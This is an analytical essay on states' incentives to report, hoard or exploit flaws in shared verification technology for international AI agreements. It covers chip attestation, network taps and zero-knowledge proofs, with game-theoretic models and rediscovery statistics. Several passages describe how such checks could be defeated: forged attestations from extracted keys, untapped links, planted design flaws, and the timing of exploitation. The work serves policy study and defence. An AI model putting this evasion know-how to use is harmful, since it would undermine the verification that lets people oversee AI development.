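# Disclosure duties and incentives when a state finds a flaw in shared verification technology

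## What can go wrong in shared verification technology, and what a finder can do

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it. Inspectors count missiles, seal stores of nuclear material and measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has asked how states could check one another if they agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of their proposals depend on shared verification technology, meaning hardware, software or cryptography that several parties rely on to check one another's compliance. No AI agreement publicly in force uses it. Some parts exist as commercial products or laboratory prototypes, and the rest are only proposals.

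Technology this complex has flaws, meaning weaknesses in design, code, manufacture or procedure that make it give wrong results or reveal information it should protect. The finder is whoever first learns of a flaw. This may be a company, a laboratory or a lone researcher, but the hardest case is a state that belongs to the agreement. Such a state can report the flaw, use it to cheat or spy, or keep it for later, and the agreement's survival may depend on which it prefers.

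### Why rivals would share their tools

Nuclear inspectors can measure a sample of uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computation. Satellites and spies can show that a data centre exists, but they reveal little about what its chips compute. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore concludes that the state being checked has to take part in the verification.

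Taking part is risky for the state being checked. To prove that it trained a model within the rules, it must expose something about the training, and the models, algorithms and data involved may be among its most valuable secrets. It therefore needs to be sure that the verification device won't steal them, while the checking state needs to be sure that nobody can fool the device. If either state built the device alone, the other would have good reason to refuse it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and enforce agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to settle on a standard design that all sides have examined.

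Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to declare every large AI training run and to keep each run within common rules. A joint treaty body runs the verification. Three tools check the declarations: attestation by the chips, network taps that both states have vetted, and a cryptographic proof. Both states install the same designs in their data centres, so each state uses them to check the other and is also checked by them. The example is invented, but each tool comes from published work.

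### What each tool does, and what a state must trust

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what hardware or software it is running. The chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot read. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software, which records what the chip does, and the chip signs that record with the key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the signed record could confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data. To rely on a signature from one of State A's chips, State B has to trust the chip's designer and factory, the completeness of the record and, above all, the secrecy of the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. By the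 same reasoning, they could fake a statement about training. State A has to trust that the chip will not leak State A's models.

A network tap copies data that passes between the machines in a data centre. It keeps only a random sample, because the full flow at a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, by Baker and colleagues' estimate. Secured computers then compare the sample with the declared training run, a step Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler position for the taps, on the link between the data centre and the outside world. B must trust that the taps cover every relevant link and that nobody has tampered with the sample, while A must trust that the device contains no hidden function for espionage or sabotage.

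A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies such proofs to training language models, gives the standard definition. It pairs a public statement, *x*, with a witness, *w*, the secret information that makes *x* true. The prover shows that it knows such a *w* without revealing it, and the checker does not have to repeat the computation. In the example, *x* might say that the declared procedure, run on data with a certain digital fingerprint, produced a model with another fingerprint, while *w* would contain the data and the model.

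Such a system needs completeness, which means that an honest prover can always produce a proof that the checker accepts. It also needs soundness, which means that if *x* is false, so that no witness for it exists, a prover with realistic computing power has at most a tiny probability ε, for instance 2⁻¹²⁸, of getting a proof of *x* accepted. The states have to trust both the mathematics behind that bound and the code that implements it, which can contain mistakes, as the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash learned. They must also have chosen the right statement to prove, since even a perfect proof about a declared run gives no evidence about an undeclared one.

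Proofs for AI are at an early stage. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove single outputs, training steps, or a chosen property of a training run. It treats fine-tuning as the natural starting point because only a small added component changes while the large model stays fixed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that proving full training is much harder than proving outputs, and describes work on full training as prototypes.

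### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including chip attestation and network taps. They intend each layer, once fully built, to verify compliance on its own, so that several together provide redundancy.

| Layer | How it would work | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign traces of their own activity | Severe security problems, including suppliers that the checking state distrusts |
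| 2. Network taps | Jointly vetted devices intercept data between chips for comparison with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| 3. Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate total computing, and secured chips re-run parts of the declared work | Limited precision and unsolved technical problems |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
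| 5. Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| 6. National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence through spies, intercepts and cyber operations | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

The proof in the running example would check that a declared run took place as declared. In this scheme, re-running parts of the work serves that purpose in layer 3, so the proof is not a separate layer.

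Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers (the chips, taps and sensors) until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. They think the three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Other assessments mostly agree. Scher and Thiergart find that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research and development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though inspection cannot monitor continuously. Harack and colleagues, the most hopeful, judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. On any of these views, two states that installed the technical layers soon should expect to find flaws in them.

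The layers also affect how useful a flaw is. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point, and forging attestations helps little if the taps would catch the same violation. Exploiting a chip flaw at scale also takes people, any of whom may reveal it. A finder therefore has to consider what else could prevent or expose a violation that relies on the flaw.

### Flaws that hide cheating, leak secrets or raise false alarms

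Commercial attestation has already failed in this way. In October 2025 researchers obtained secret keys, including some attestation keys, from fully updated Intel and AMD systems and showed that such keys could defeat protections on Nvidia's AI chips (The Hacker News, 2025). In April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed a separate AMD flaw that, according to Tom's Hardware, let attackers forge attestation reports. A treaty design would presumably get closer scrutiny than these ordinary products, but it would also attract intelligence services with far larger budgets than a university group.

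The effect of a flaw matters more to its finder than its location. A cheating flaw lets a violation pass as compliance. A soundness failure in the proof is the purest example, but a stolen attestation key or an untapped cable can have the same effect. Silence benefits a state that plans a violation or wants to keep that option open. A report benefits states that intend to comply and doubt that their rivals do, as well as third countries that have no advanced AI programme and rely on the agreement for protection. Silence is risky even for A, because B uses the same chips and its engineers may find the flaw and use it first. The scale of the violation also matters. Aarne and Petrie think that breaking rules on model development would require compromising many devices, whereas a few might be enough for forbidden fine-tuning.

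A spying flaw lets one party learn secrets that the technology was meant to protect. If A leads in AI and B lags, A has more secrets to lose and B gains more from such a flaw, so B has a motive to stay silent and A has a motive to report it. The flaw can be harmful even if it affects few devices. According to Aarne and Petrie, a single compromised device may be enough to take a powerful model out of the monitored system.

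The remaining class, false-alarm flaws, makes honest parties look guilty. The software that analyses the taps might misread an unusual but legal training run. The accused state benefits when such a flaw is reported, but it will often discover the problem only after an alarm, when its explanation sounds like an excuse. Its rival may prefer not to report the flaw. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from requests for clarification through more intrusive checks to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties, all of which burden the state under suspicion. However, once everyone knows that the tool raises false alarms, a guilty state can blame a true alarm on the flaw, so reporting the flaw without a repair may help cheaters as well as innocent states.

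In a zero-knowledge proof, the classes of flaw correspond to the formal properties. A failure of soundness lets a state hide cheating, a failure of zero knowledge leaks secrets, and a failure of completeness leaves an honest state unable to prove its innocence. In hardware, one flaw can fall into several classes. Anyone who held the keys to another state's chips might forge evidence of compliance, read protected data, or sign an incriminating statement in that state's name.

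### Planted flaws

Most flaws are honest mistakes, but a state, or a company acting for it, can also plant one. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They expect subtle weaknesses to be even harder to spot in physical defences, where the science is less mature.

A duty to report works differently when a flaw may have been planted. The state that planted it has known about it from the start, so complying would mean confessing. If another state discovers the flaw, reporting it is in effect an accusation, which that state may be unable to prove because a well-made planted flaw looks like a mistake.

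Some defences work specifically against planting. Each device could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs disagree. Inspectors could also tear down a random sample of finished devices. If they examine a share *p* of all devices and *n* devices have been tampered with, the chance that the sample includes at least one tampered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie put this chance at 63 per cent when one device in 1,000 is examined and 1,000 tampered devices are in circulation. Sampling can catch changes made during manufacture, but not a flaw planted in the agreed design, because the flawed devices would all match the blueprint. For that case, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests developing the technology in the open, with large rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

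### What the finder can do

A state that finds a flaw can report it to the treaty body. Both states can then act on it, but the rival also gets a description of a usable weakness, possibly before any repair exists. The finder can instead report to the maker alone, which is normal practice for commercial products, but the maker of a treaty chip is likely to be a company in A or in B, subject to that state's government. The finder can also tell an ally, which can confirm the finding and adjust its own defences, but is one more government that may leak the secret or use it. Finally, the finder can publish the flaw, which informs honest users and potential cheats at the same time.

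The finder can also exploit the flaw immediately, or hoard it by keeping it secret and saving it for later use. Hoarding can appeal even to a state that has no current wish to cheat. State A may intend to comply but still want a way out of the rules in case State B breaks them. A hoarded flaw loses value over time, though, because a routine update may close it.

A finder can also quietly stop relying on the tool, an option that is easy to overlook. Suppose B learns that A could forge attestations. B says nothing, discounts every signed statement from A's chips, and relies instead on the taps, inspectors and its spies. This protects B fairly well and leaves it free to use the same flaw itself, but third countries go on trusting a tool that B knows is broken. Outsiders may be unable to distinguish this from hoarding.

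A state can also switch between these courses, for example by hoarding a flaw for a year and reporting it once a rival seems close to finding it. Some governments already use an internal procedure, called an equities process, to decide whether to report or retain flaws in ordinary software. If a company or researcher finds the flaw and tells only their home government, that government has all the same options.

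### Why ordinary disclosure is a poor guide

The AMD flaw of 2026 is an example of disclosure working well. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported the flaw to AMD, which published a notice, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on 14 April 2026 and thanked them in it. The notice dates the fixes for AMD's main server processors to November and December 2025. In this procedure, called coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can repair the flaw, then tells others after an agreed delay. States A and B could copy the procedure, but they would lack several of the conditions that made it work.

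The Zurich researchers were under no suspicion, but State A runs the same chips as B under the same rules, so its report invites questions about how long A has known and whether it has already used the flaw. B also learns something about the skill of A's experts, and perhaps that they have been taking treaty equipment apart. Even legitimate work can put a state in this position. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that inspectors in data centres could learn in detail about the installed hardware and its vulnerabilities.

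A researcher who reports a flaw in a commercial processor mostly protects strangers, whom the researcher doesn't wish to harm, but when A reports a flaw in a treaty chip, it protects its rivals. If the flaw allows spying, A may lose its own best means of spying on B's laboratories. Reporting a flaw that allows cheating takes an advantage away from both states, though B may not have known it had one.

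Repair is also harder, because no neutral vendor can push an update to everyone. The vendor usually decides which system software a chip will accept. If that vendor is a company in A, B has reason to fear that the repair contains a new, planted flaw, and vetting it jointly would leave the old flaw open for longer. Baker and colleagues suggest that approval could pass from the vendor to a chosen verifier. That would help with software, but flaws in the hardware itself typically can't be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million leading AI chips at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars. A vendor may also decline responsibility for a flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company's response to the break of October 2025, puts physical attacks of that kind outside the scope of what its products promise to stop. In the running example, the state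 with the strongest motive to cheat keeps its chips in its own buildings, where it could attempt such attacks.

Finally, a report can damage the agreement it is meant to protect. Customers who hear of a processor flaw install the update and carry on, but a state that learns its rival could have cheated has to wonder what the rival did before the repair, and past attestations may no longer be reliable evidence. Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires AI hardware to be powered off when the treaty body judges that current verification methods cannot give sufficient assurance. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means that reporting a serious flaw in a shared chip could immediately lead to the shutdown of the reporting state's own data centres as well as its rival's.

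## When reporting pays: a model of the finder's choice

A state that reports a serious flaw in a treaty chip may have to switch off its own data centres, so it will first consider the value of staying silent. That value depends largely on timing, because a secret flaw is useful only until somebody repairs it, and each use makes a repair more likely. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off for a state that can break into a rival's computers and has to decide when to do so. The same reasoning applies to a cheating flaw or a spying flaw in shared verification technology. The model doesn't include an option to report, but one is easy to add.

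### What a hoarded flaw is worth

Time in the model passes in periods, say years. Each year the holder learns the current stakes, *s*, meaning how much it would gain by using the flaw now. It does not know what the stakes will be in later years, only how likely each level is. A party to an AI agreement might gain little from cheating in most years and a great deal in a year when its rival seems about to abandon the rules. Three other quantities matter:

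- *w*, the discount factor, is how much a gain next year counts compared with the same gain today.
- *S*, which Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, is the chance that the flaw still works next year if the holder uses it now.
- *P*, or persistence, is the chance that it still works next year if the holder leaves it alone.

The holder chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the flaw whenever the stakes reach it. With a low threshold it acts often but wastes the flaw on small gains. With a high one it may wait so long that somebody closes the flaw first. Let *V* be the average value of holding the flaw at the start of a year, before the holder learns the stakes. Then

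*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × (E[*s* | *s* ≥ *T*] + *wSV*) + Pr(*s* < *T*) × *wPV*

The first term covers the years in which the holder acts. It gains the average stakes of such years, E[*s* | *s* ≥ *T*], which Axelrod and Iliev write as *G*(*T*), and it keeps the flaw for the following year with probability *S*. The second term covers the years in which it waits. *V* appears on both sides because a holder whose flaw survives faces the same problem again a year later. Solving for *V* gives

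*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × E[*s* | *s* ≥ *T*] / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev look for the best threshold by putting one value of *T* after another into this formula. There is a shortcut, which does not appear in their paper. In any one year, using the flaw is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*. The holder should act as soon as the first amount is at least as large as the second, so the best threshold is

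*T* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

Using the flaw raises the chance of losing it by *P* − *S*, so the threshold equals the future value that use puts at risk. The rule agrees with the paper's examples, where a die roll sets the stakes. For *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.1, Axelrod and Iliev find that the flaw is worth most, 4.29, to a holder that acts on a roll of 3 or more. The rule gives a threshold of 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.29, or about 2.7, which a roll exceeds only when it is 3 or more.

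### Faster rediscovery and the temptation to act early

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that they reach *T* is then 1 − *T*, and their average when they do is (1 + *T*)/2. Putting these into the equation for *V*, together with the rule for *T*, leaves a quadratic:

*w*²(*P* − *S*)²*V*² − 2(1 − *wS*)*V* + 1 = 0

Take *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.1, so that a flaw rarely survives being used. If *P* = 0.9, the equation becomes 0.5184*V*² − 1.82*V* + 1 = 0. Its smaller root is *V* ≈ 0.68, so the threshold *T* is 0.72 × 0.68 ≈ 0.49. (The larger root would put the threshold above 1, but the stakes never exceed 1.) If *P* = 0.5, the equation is 0.1296*V*² − 1.82*V* + 1 = 0, which gives *V* ≈ 0.57 and *T* ≈ 0.21.

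*P* falls mainly because of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw and may then report it. In the example, faster rediscovery reduces the flaw's value by only 16 per cent but more than halves the threshold. A holder that would have waited for a year in the upper half of the range before acting now acts in about four years out of five. This is a drawback of relying on rapid discovery to make hoarding pointless, because a state that expects to lose a flaw soon has a reason to use it first.

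Now let the holder report. Write *R* for its net benefit from doing so. *R* includes safer devices at home and a more reliable check on the rival, minus the suspicion, shutdowns and other costs that a report brings. If the state decides once, in the year it finds the flaw, it should report when *R* is larger than both *s* + *wSV* and *wPV*. These are the amounts that *R* has to beat in three different years:

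| Stakes in the year of discovery | If *P* = 0.9 | If *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (quiet year) | 0.55, by waiting | 0.26, by waiting |
| 0.3 | 0.55, by waiting | 0.35, by using the flaw |
| 0.9 (crisis) | 0.96, by using the flaw | 0.95, by using the flaw |

Faster rediscovery makes reporting much easier to justify in a quiet year but has little effect in a crisis. An agreement would therefore do best to collect reports while relations are calm. None of the amounts in the table is negative, so if reporting does the finder more harm than good, no rate of rediscovery will make it worthwhile in this model. Payments for reporting and penalties for silence would have to make up the difference. This simple comparison leaves out a further reason to wait, which is that a state may be able to report later.

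Rediscovery weakens the motive to hoard far more for a state that keeps the flaw as insurance than for one that already plans to cheat soon, which barely cares whether the flaw will last. The cautious hoarders may well be more numerous. Suppose A means to comply and wants the flaw only in case B breaks out of the agreement. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that B does so, in which case the stakes are 1; otherwise they are 0. With *w* and *S* as before, the flaw is worth 0.22 if *P* = 0.9 and 0.09 if *P* = 0.5, a drop of 60 per cent. In a quiet year, a report has to be worth more than only 0.18 in the first case and 0.04 in the second for A to prefer it.

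Stealth makes a flaw more valuable to its holder. If *P* stays at 0.9 but *S* rises to 0.8, because using the flaw leaves almost no trace, *V* rises to 1.83, more than two and a half times its previous value. The threshold drops to 0.17, so the holder uses the flaw in most years. An example would be a forged attestation that no other layer of verification could contradict. Taps, inspectors and whistleblowers that might expose the violation lower *S*, which reduces what the holder gives up by reporting.

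Additional layers also lower *P* if a cheat needs a separate flaw in each. Axelrod and Iliev make a similar point about Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws, they infer that its persistence was probably low, which put its makers under pressure to use it soon. If four flaws each independently have a 94 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance that all four last is 78 per cent.

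The best threshold also depends on how uneven the stakes are. When Axelrod and Iliev replace the die's payoffs of 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the threshold rises because the rare large gains are worth waiting for. Stakes under an AI agreement are probably uneven in this way. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate. Several years without detected cheating would therefore be weak evidence that no party is holding a flaw in reserve.

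### When the rival may hold the same flaw

Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that their model has one player and propose a two-sided game as future work. Leaving out the second player is a serious omission for shared devices, because B runs the same chips as A. If B finds A's hoarded flaw and reports it, A loses the flaw, and *P* already accounts for that. If B finds it and keeps quiet, the flaw still works and *P* stays high, so in the one-player model this outcome is a success for A, even though A is now exposed to the same flaw.

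Moore, Friedman and Procaccia analysed the two-sided problem in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (2010). In their first game, two rival states depend on the same software. Which state finds a flaw first, and whether the other finds it too, is random. A state that finds the flaw cannot tell whether it is the first. It can report the flaw to the maker, who repairs it for everybody at once, or stockpile it. If either state reports, both get 0. If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, these effects cancel out. As long as the flaw stays open, each state also suffers a harm, δ, between 0 and 1. For Moore and colleagues, δ is mostly the damage that criminals and other outsiders do with unrepaired software. In a treaty, it could stand for the risk that a third state uses the flaw or that the agreement collapses.

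In the basic version with evenly matched states, each is equally likely to find the flaw first, and the other then finds it half the time. For δ = 0.2 the average payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B reports | B stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| **A stockpiles** | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

A does better by stockpiling whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stockpile and get −0.2, although both would get 0 if both reported. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides' separate interests lead them to a result that neither wants.

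When the shared harm is larger, with δ above one third, a state does better by reporting if its rival stockpiles. At δ = 0.5, for example, it loses 0.375 by reporting and 0.5 if it also stockpiles. But a state still does better by stockpiling if its rival reports, so only one of them reports. If their skills are unequal, the less capable one reports.

Mutual reporting is an equilibrium (neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone) only when δ = 1. If B always reports, A risks nothing by stockpiling, because either B also finds the flaw and has it repaired, or B misses it and A has a private advantage. A therefore gains from stockpiling unless the shared harm is as large as that advantage.

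Moore and colleagues don't consider values of δ above 1, but a verification agreement might produce them. If leaving a flaw open carries a large enough risk of an uncontrolled AI race, a state may expect to lose more from the open flaw than it could gain by holding it alone. Mutual reporting is then stable in their game. Governments may not see their situation that way, however. Their intelligence services would probably do much of the calculation, and Moore and colleagues suspect that military commanders underestimate the social cost of insecure systems.

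Two features of treaty devices make reporting less attractive than it is in the game. The game assumes that reporting does no harm to the state that reports, but a report about a treaty chip can bring accusations and a shutdown, so δ would have to be higher still. The game also assumes that a state cannot both protect itself and keep the flaw for attack, since a repair reaches both sides. But B can quietly discount A's attestations, which gives it some of the protection of a report while it keeps the flaw.

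In a second game, Moore and colleagues let states use the flaw to attack, and mutual reporting is never an equilibrium. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so they have no shared interest to protect. An agreement that both sides value is more like the first game, but it could become like the second if the parties came to expect it to collapse.

Moore and colleagues also separate the chance of rediscovery, *r*, from the states' relative skill. For evenly matched states, their payoffs imply that both stockpile as long as

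δ ≤ (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

If *r* = 0.1, both states stockpile until the shared harm reaches 82 per cent of the advantage of holding the flaw alone. If *r* = 0.5 the figure is 33 per cent, and if *r* = 0.9 it is 5 per cent. Above that threshold only one state reports the flaws it finds, but its reporting is more useful when rediscovery is frequent. A flaw that either state finds stays hidden only if the stockpiler finds it first and the reporter then misses it. The probability of this is (1 − *r*)/2, which is 45 per cent for *r* = 0.1 and 5 per cent for *r* = 0.9.

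Rediscovery encourages reporting in one model but early use in Axelrod and Iliev's, because the holder in their model has no way to report. A state that can wait, report or attack has less reason to wait if it expects its rival to find the same flaw. Whether it then reports or attacks depends mostly on the stakes at that moment.

Repeated dealings might also help, since states that deal with one another for years can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. But this works only if each state can see what the other has done, and a state that finds a flaw and says nothing looks the same as one that has found none.

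### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Both models need data on the rate of rediscovery, which are scarce because holders of secret flaws don't publish lists. Axelrod and Iliev relied on a finding that independent parties had rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of flaws in Chrome and Firefox over three years, and concluded that persistence was close to 1. Two studies published in 2017 produced higher figures, which differ from each other by a factor of two to four.

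Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to this kind of stockpile for their RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. A private research group, which they call BUSBY, gave them information on more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws with no public fix. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and over half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown when data collection ended. Ablon and Bogart counted how many of the group's flaws other people had discovered and made public.

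In the median year, this happened to 5.76 per cent of the stockpile. The median over 90 days was 0.87 per cent, while the share over the whole 14 years was 40 per cent, so any such figure means little without its time span. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw, such as its type or the platform it affected, that reliably predicted how long it would last, but the sample may have been too small to show one. Exploits from outside sellers lasted only 1.4 years on average. Flaws that a state buys or shares with allies may also be short-lived, though the report does not establish why the purchased exploits did not last as long.

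Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and company records of reported flaws in four pieces of software whose code is largely open. They counted how often a second party independently reported the same flaw before the public learned of it. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that many websites use, where they also included medium ones.

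| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported again | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (cryptographic library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. The first version, from July, overstated the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because it counted some reports that Google's testing system had generated twice. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

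Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the studies to what each one measured. They looked at any pair of finders who both wanted a repair, while the RAND study compared one skilled group's secret stock of flaws with what later became public. Such a group chooses flaws for use in operations, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that it also searches differently from people who hunt flaws to publish them. RAND had exact dates for only 127 of its flaws, about nine for each year. Even allowing for the difference in what was measured, Herr and colleagues reject RAND's rates as too low, especially the rate of less than 1 per cent within 90 days.

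Their own figures are probably too low as well. People have little reason to report a flaw again once its repair is public, which may happen within seven days for open-source projects. Records can also omit repeat discoveries. Two teams independently discovered Heartbleed, a famous flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, yet the project's records credit only one of them. However, some finders in reward programmes submit the same flaw under several names, which raises the count.

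The most important gap for the finder's choice is that neither study can detect a flaw that two parties hold in secret at the same time, because each study needs at least one public report or disclosure. A 2017 leak offers a small glimpse of what governments keep. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released tools of the US National Security Agency, including exploits for five serious flaws. According to Herr and colleagues, someone else had already found and used one of the five, and the maker of the affected product had repaired it. They advise against treating this as a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked. The leak also shows that a hoarder can lose its flaws to theft, even if nobody rediscovers them.

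If the two studies' figures are used as rough yearly losses in Axelrod and Iliev's model, *P* is about 0.94 for RAND's stockpile, 0.87 for Herr and colleagues' whole sample and 0.78 for Android. With *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.1, a flaw is then worth 0.71, 0.67 or 0.63, and the threshold for using it is 0.53, 0.46 or 0.39. The dispute between the studies therefore has less effect on the value of a flaw than on how long its holder should wait to use it. RAND's bought exploits fall well below this range. If their risk of exposure was the same each year, their average life of 1.4 years implies a *P* of about 0.49, close to the pessimistic case in the worked example.

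### When machines do the searching

Data collection for these studies ended in 2016 and 2017, so their rates are not direct evidence about AI systems that search for flaws. The studies do include an early case of automated searching. Google's ClusterFuzz feeds junk data into Chrome until it crashes, then checks whether the crash points to a security flaw. Herr and colleagues count it as a rediscovery when ClusterFuzz and an outside researcher find the same flaw. They argue that if a tool is widely available, malicious searchers are more likely to use it too.

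An AI system that can read a chip design or a cryptographic program would have the same effect on a larger scale. For zero-knowledge proofs, this concern is no longer only theoretical, because AI helped find a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash in 2026. In 2014, with the growing trade in exploits in mind, Axelrod and Iliev concluded that more intensive searching reduces persistence, leads holders to act at lower stakes and therefore sooner, and lowers the price of each exploit.

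How far persistence falls probably depends on whether rivals search with similar tools. If A and B give the same published design to AI models of similar ability, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, and *r* for those flaws could come close to 1. A hoarder can test this by giving the design to a model that anyone can buy. If the model finds the secret flaw in an afternoon, the hoarder should assume that its rival already knows about it. The case for silence about such flaws is weak, at least in a quiet year.

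If a flaw has survived repeated scans by the best public models, its finder has some reason to think it will last and may value it more highly than before. A state with a better private model would have a similar reason to expect its flaws to last, since it could find flaws that its rival cannot. AI-driven discovery could thus clear out the common flaws and leave a smaller number that are well worth keeping secret, mostly held by the most advanced party.

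If a much stronger model were released, every state hoarding flaws would learn at the same time that those flaws might soon expire, and the states' thresholds would all fall together. In calm conditions this could bring a wave of reports, but during a crisis it might lead a state to use its flaws before the opportunity disappears. Speed of repair also matters, because the parties may need months to vet a fix for a treaty device, and during that time a model that has found a flaw once can find it again for someone else.

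### From browsers to treaty devices

Chrome and Android run on enormous numbers of machines, and anyone can study them. A jointly built security processor might exist in a few thousand copies kept under seal, which the public and most researchers could never handle. Fewer people would look for its flaws or have a professional reason to publish them, and routine updates would rarely remove a flaw by accident. This suggests that persistence would be higher than in the 2017 studies.

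Yet the people who did look would be unusually capable and would look for the same kinds of flaw. Both states' intelligence services would examine the device for ways to extract keys, forge statements or read protected data, so the rival's chance of finding a given flaw could be high even if an outsider's chance is tiny. This is the worst combination for reporting, because the hoarder's flaw survives when no outsider publishes it, and the rival may well hold it too.

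How closely the commercial pattern applies also depends on what the device contains. The tools that could be ready soonest rely on commercial chips and standard cryptography, which researchers constantly attack, as the Intel and AMD breaks described earlier show. Flaws in those parts should follow something like the commercial pattern, but flaws in parts made only for the treaty may not. The closest match in Herr and colleagues' data is OpenSSL, which has the lowest rate of the four, but two repeated reports out of 57 are too few to support any conclusion, especially since the data omit Heartbleed's second discovery. Herr and colleagues call for research on cryptographic libraries and widely used embedded components because their results may not apply there.

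The number of flaws in the device is just as uncertain. Ablon and Bogart point out that two searchers may seldom find the same flaw either because flaws are plentiful, in which case reporting one gives little protection, or because flaws are very hard to find. The second explanation seems more likely for a small, carefully checked treaty device. Each report would then remove a large part of what a cheat could use, and each unreported flaw would be correspondingly valuable.

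The parties could measure the rediscovery rate themselves instead of borrowing one from browsers. A treaty body could give the same device to two separate teams and compare their results. If the first team found 20 flaws, the second found 15, and five were the same, then the second team would have rediscovered a quarter of the first team's flaws. If all flaws were equally easy to find, the device would have about 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Teams from rival states would give the most useful estimate, though each would have a reason to withhold its most valuable find.

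## How governments decide today whether to report software flaws

When a government finds a software flaw, its agencies rarely agree on what to do about it. Intelligence agencies may want to exploit the flaw, while the officials who protect the government's networks want the vendor to fix it. The United States settles such disputes through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the best documented process of this kind. An "equity" is an agency's stake in what happens to the flaw. The VEP was not designed for treaty equipment, but a US agency that found a flaw in a shared verification device would probably start there unless an agreement specified a different process.

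In 2010 the U.S. government created a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, and it kept the process secret until 2014. That year, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, a press report alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about the Heartbleed flaw for two years. Intelligence officials denied it and revealed the process to support their denial. They did not mention that agencies had failed to follow it between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that in those years the NSA alone reviewed the flaws it found. The current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless an agency can show an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement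 or national security.

### From discovery to decision

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. The definition of a vulnerability excludes badly configured devices but covers hardware design and security procedures as well as code, so a way to extract an attestation key from a chip would qualify.

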